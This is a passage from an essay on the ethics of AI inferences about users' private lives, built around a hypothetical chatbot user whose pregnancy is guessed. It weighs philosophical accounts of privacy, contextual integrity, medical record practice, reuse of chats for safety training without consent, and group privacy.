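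Mainz doubts that a person can waive a right only by intending to. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so a person can consent without meaning to. Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson demand too much. If the data scientist knew that seeing the truck would make him guess his neighbor's politics, their view would require him to look away, or to cover his ears when the neighbor talked about it.

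That objection works well against a duty on neighbors but less well against a duty on companies, because a provider, unlike a neighbor, can decide in advance what its system will record. For example, Anthropic's default is not to save health information in Claude's memory, but Claude can still discuss nausea with a user.

The principle covers only drawing an inference, not storing, sharing or acting on it. Mainz accepts that Facebook may wrong people by using inferences about their politics to manipulate them. The information must also come from a legitimate source, and Mainz suggests that it would not if Tom had asked about Smith's treatment knowing that Smith did not realize what the answer would reveal. The principle would not cover a chatbot that asked Mara sympathetic questions to find out whether to show her advertisements for prams. Mainz also assumes throughout that the inference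 is correct.

The premise about innocent steps is also open to doubt when a system combines many facts. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* gives the example of a stalker who does not need a victim's current address because a system can infer where she probably lives. Mainz could reply that the wrong lies in the stalking. But if a company can foresee that use, it seems reasonable to object to its system working out her address for strangers, even before any of them stalks her.

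### Does it matter that the guess is only probable?

The model wrote that Mara was "probably" pregnant. Someone might argue that this reveals nothing private, because the probability describes people who write similar messages, not Mara herself. Munch examines such inferences, which have the form "most Fs are Gs, this person is an F, so this person is probably a G".

Munch argues that the leading explanations of why it is wrong to X-ray someone's safe, such as the risk that others will abuse what they learn, often apply to statistical inferences too. An employer who is 90% sure that Mara is pregnant may pass her over for promotion, just as an employer who has seen her test result might. Munch therefore thinks that people have an interest in *credal privacy*, which concerns how confident others are about their private affairs, even if that confidence falls short of belief.

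Mainz answers that X-raying a safe is objectionable because of how the viewer gets the information, whereas a statistical inference can start from legitimately obtained facts. This may explain why the X-ray, which resembles breaking in, seems worse. It doesn't explain why the effect on Mara's career should count for less when her employer learned of the pregnancy from a prediction. Still, Munch's argument doesn't show that every statistical guess is a violation, and Munch accepts that some may be justified.

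In a joint paper, *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz consider a man who posts his genetic test result online and so reveals that his identical twin has the same risk of heart disease. They argue that, except in special cases like this one, people do not wrong others by sharing facts about themselves that reveal something about someone else. They reason that a duty is fair only if people can find out what it requires of them, and a speaker usually cannot know what a listener will be able to infer.

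Munch and Mainz argue that sharing a fact does not waive whatever rights a person has against inferences from it. For example, someone who sends a friend a beach photograph may not realize that it shows early signs of skin cancer, so it would be unfair to treat the photograph as permission to infer the illness.

This fits poorly with Mainz's earlier claim that a person who waives a right over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it. Mainz could still defend the Inference Principle by denying that people have any right against inferences about them. But then Mara's decision to share her symptoms would not explain why the company may draw conclusions from them.

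Under their argument, companies also have less of an excuse than users. Mara has no practical way to learn what a model can infer from a message about nausea, but the provider can test it. Munch and Mainz similarly argue that organizations that release anonymized databases can be expected to know the common ways of re-identifying people.

### Can a belief itself wrong someone?

Part of the case for the Inference Principle is that merely having a thought does not violate anyone's rights. The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argued in 2018 that a belief can wrong a person, apart from how the believer formed it or what it leads to. In their example, a man who has stopped drinking comes home from a reception where another guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. She has fairly good evidence and may never act on her belief, but he has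 some reason to feel wronged by it.

Basu's view is hard to apply to a sentence that nobody reads, because it concerns what one person believes about another, and it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. Even if it does, a trace containing "she is probably pregnant" followed by other possible causes is more like a hypothesis than a settled opinion. If the provider deletes it an hour later, Mara has little to complain about under Basu's argument.

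The memory entry is closer to a belief. The system consults it, treats it as true and changes its replies accordingly, which is much of what a belief does in a person. If a colleague reads the entry and is convinced, then a person believes it too. But even then, the belief that Mara is pregnant doesn't accuse her of anything, unlike the belief that a sober man has relapsed. Basu's argument therefore applies better to a safety score that marks an innocent user as dangerous, at least once a reviewer accepts the score.

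Munch defends a related duty to suspend judgment about other people's private affairs, but concedes that this duty depends on people having some direct control over their beliefs, which many philosophers doubt. A company avoids this difficulty because it can program its system not to save conclusions about people.

### Contextual integrity

The theories of control and access leave out why a person shared information and with whom, though both matter in ordinary life. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that each social setting has norms about how personal information should move, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks them. The norms depend on the type of information, on who sends it, who receives it and whom it is about, and on the conditions under which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a symptom with a specialist but not with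 the patient's landlord.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the theory to an inference. A woman applying for a loan gives a lender her name and address, and the lender's AI agent infers that she is a woman in a small town. She supplied every fact the agent used, but the norms under which she gave her name did not include using it to classify her by sex. The paper therefore treats an agent's reasoning trace as "governed information, not operational exhaust", and says the lender should know what its agent infers and prevent inferences that serve no purpose.

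For Mara, the theory gives different answers for different uses of the same guess:

| Use of the guess | Who receives it, and why | Does it fit the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising her about work | The model, to answer her | Yes |
| Checking the chat for danger | A classifier, to protect her or others | Probably, if the provider has told her |
| Training a misuse classifier | Developers and perhaps reviewers, to protect other people | Doubtful if she has opted out |
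| Choosing advertisements for baby clothes | An advertising system, to earn money | No |

The theory is less decisive about safety than about advertising because chatbots are too new to have settled norms. A user may treat the same chatbot as a search engine in the morning and as a therapist at night. Someone who thinks of it as software may expect the company to study how people use it, but someone confiding in it may not. If norms simply followed company practice, a provider could make any use acceptable by continuing it long enough. The theory therefore needs a standard for judging existing norms, such as whether they help people get the honest advice they came for.

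In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) defend the theory against the resigned view that AI can infer everything from everything, so it is pointless for the law to protect health data more strictly than shopping data. They argue that this view exaggerates what AI can do. Developers often force something complex, such as a person's emotional state, to fit whatever data they have, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call *conceptual overfitting*. For example, a developer might build a classifier that measures how often Mara uses sad words and label the result distress.

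They concede that inference weakens rules based only on types of data, and recommend also considering who uses the information and for what purpose. This is sensible for chat logs, where a question about work can also be a question about health.

### Notes by doctors and therapists

Doctors also write down guesses about people without asking permission. If Mara told her doctor about the nausea, the doctor might write "possible pregnancy", and few people would think this wronged her. Munch quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that it is literally a doctor's business to keep track of a patient's health, because their relationship entitles the doctor to know.

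Patients have only partial control over these notes. Under US health privacy law, they can see most of their medical records and ask for corrections, but a doctor who thinks an entry is accurate can refuse to change it. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Patients have no general right to see the separate notes a therapist keeps on what they discussed in a session. But the therapist usually needs the patient's written permission to share those notes. One exception lets a clinic use them to train students under supervision.

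If a therapist may keep notes that the patient cannot read, and even use them for teaching, a chatbot company might claim the same freedom. The comparison supports the company on one point, which is that a person who asks for help cannot expect to approve every sentence the helper writes.

But the doctor owes the patient confidentiality and can lose the right to practice for breaking it, while most chatbot companies have no such duty. The doctor can also order a pregnancy test before acting on the guess, and usually needs the note because someone will treat the patient again. A chatbot that answers one question about work doesn't need to remember a pregnancy. If a company wants to be free to keep private notes as a therapist does, it should also accept limits on sharing them.

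Medicine also separates treatment from later research. Patients in England can stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning, and opting out doesn't affect their care. The opt-out has exceptions, such as some work on infectious diseases, and doesn't cover anonymized data. A similar rule for chatbots would let Mara get advice without becoming a research subject, but would allow a narrow exception for serious dangers.

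### Reuse for safety without consent

Suppose Mara has opted out of training, and a classifier wrongly flags her question about painkillers in pregnancy. The legal tests for reusing her chat don't settle whether it is morally acceptable for the company to use it to make the system safer even though she has refused.

The strongest reason to allow it is that safety benefits everyone. A better misuse classifier protects even people who have never used the chatbot. People who opt out still benefit from the examples that others supplied, which can seem unfair.

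In a well-known reply to arguments of this type, Nozick imagined neighbors who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that someone who has enjoyed listening therefore owes them a day's work. Mara did not ask for the classifier either. Safety matters more than entertainment, and people accept compulsory contributions to some public goods. But elected governments usually impose those contributions, whereas a chatbot company is not elected and profits from a safer product.

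Supporters of reuse can also argue that the intrusion is slight. If software removes Mara's name, mixes her chat with a million others and trains a classifier without anyone reading it, an access theorist may see little or no loss of privacy. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether such large-scale analysis violates anyone's right to privacy when nobody tries to identify individuals. The argument is good when the chats are actually handled this way, but much weaker if a reviewer reads Mara's chat to label it, or if a colleague could recognize her from her job and town. It also wouldn't satisfy a control theorist, because using her chat without her name still overrides her choice to opt out.

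Opponents can begin with consent, since Mara typed her question to get help, not to take part in a study. Munch opens with the story of David, a famously beautiful man whom a head of government secretly films and broadcasts around the clock because it gives so many people pleasure. Even if that pleasure outweighs the harm to David, he seems to have a complaint. Preventing attacks is a far better reason than entertaining an audience, and using one de-identified chat is nothing like constant filming. But the story still shows why a company can't answer Mara just by adding up the benefits to others. The company also has to explain why it needs chats from people who said no when others have agreed to share theirs.

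Under most current arrangements, the company also decides whether it needs to use real chats. Real chats can be cheaper than paid volunteers and may improve the product in ways unrelated to safety, so the company has an interest in finding them necessary. Hospital researchers face a similar temptation, which is one reason ethics committees review their plans. A provider could give an outside committee the power to refuse a project. The committee would only need to see the plan and the reasons for using real chats, not the chats themselves.

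Fear of being recorded could also make the system less safe. Suppose that training on flagged chats helps a chatbot respond properly to 20 more people in crisis each month, but news of the practice leads 30 others to hide how they feel. The company could easily miss those 30, because it has no record of conversations that people decided not to have. Keeping the practice secret would avoid this only until somebody found out, as happened with Project Lily, and users would be relying on a promise of privacy that the company was breaking.

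On balance, the arguments support reuse without consent mainly for confirmed attacks. Philosophers distinguish waiving a right from *forfeiting* it, which means losing it through one's own conduct. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan harm has arguably forfeited any objection to the provider studying the method. Mara has forfeited nothing by asking about painkillers, and a classifier's mistake should not override the choice she made. The provider can ask her permission to use her chat as an example of a false alarm.

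### The claims of groups

Even if the company asks Mara and she refuses, it can learn from thousands of other people how pregnant users tend to write, and apply that to her. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that privacy protections based on individual control no longer work under machine learning. Seemingly harmless data can reveal things about people, so they can't tell which of their data need protecting, and companies can combine data from many people.

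The people affected by an inference may never have used the service. In IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, Alice shares data from a health device, which helps an AI model find a raised cancer risk in her zip code. Her neighbor Bob may then face closer scrutiny from insurers, although he shared nothing and receives no notice. If Munch and Mainz are right, Alice has not wronged Bob, because she could not have known this would happen. The company that applies the prediction to him can know, so he should direct his complaint there.

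Groups can also suffer from a model's mistakes. If a model treats technical questions as a sign that a user is male, as Llama 3.3 did in Zaman and Garimella's study, a woman who asks them risks being misidentified whether or not she has opted out of training. She needs a more accurate model, or one that doesn't guess gender at all, and her privacy settings can't give her either.

De-identification does not protect a group that remains recognizable. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The consent form was broader than the explanations people remembered. The tribe objected that the work could stigmatize its members and contradicted its account of its origins. Removing individual names would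 not have answered either objection. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining samples.

The Havasupai had a tribal government that could speak for them. Many tribes now require researchers to get collective approval as well as each person's consent. Employees sometimes have a similar body, such as the works councils they elect in Germany. An employer there needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If Mara worked in Germany, the council could insist that the company's assistant not store guesses about anyone's health, and she would not have to reveal why she wanted that rule.

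People who use a chatbot at home have no such body. One proposal is a *data trust*, in which trustees manage a group's data and have a legal duty to act in the group's interests. A trust for pregnant users might let a provider use their questions to test advice about medicines but forbid advertising and require deletion after a year. It could hire experts to check the provider's claims and would have more bargaining power than Mara alone.

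Many inferences, however, concern groups that nobody would think to join. A model might group people who write at 6:40 in the morning and mention their employer, and they would not know they belonged to that group. A trust also has to decide who may represent its members, and pregnant women may disagree about research as much as anyone else. If a majority could consent for everyone, Mara might lose the choice that the opt-out gives her now. It would be fairer to let a trust require providers to meet minimum protections, and still allow each member to refuse more.
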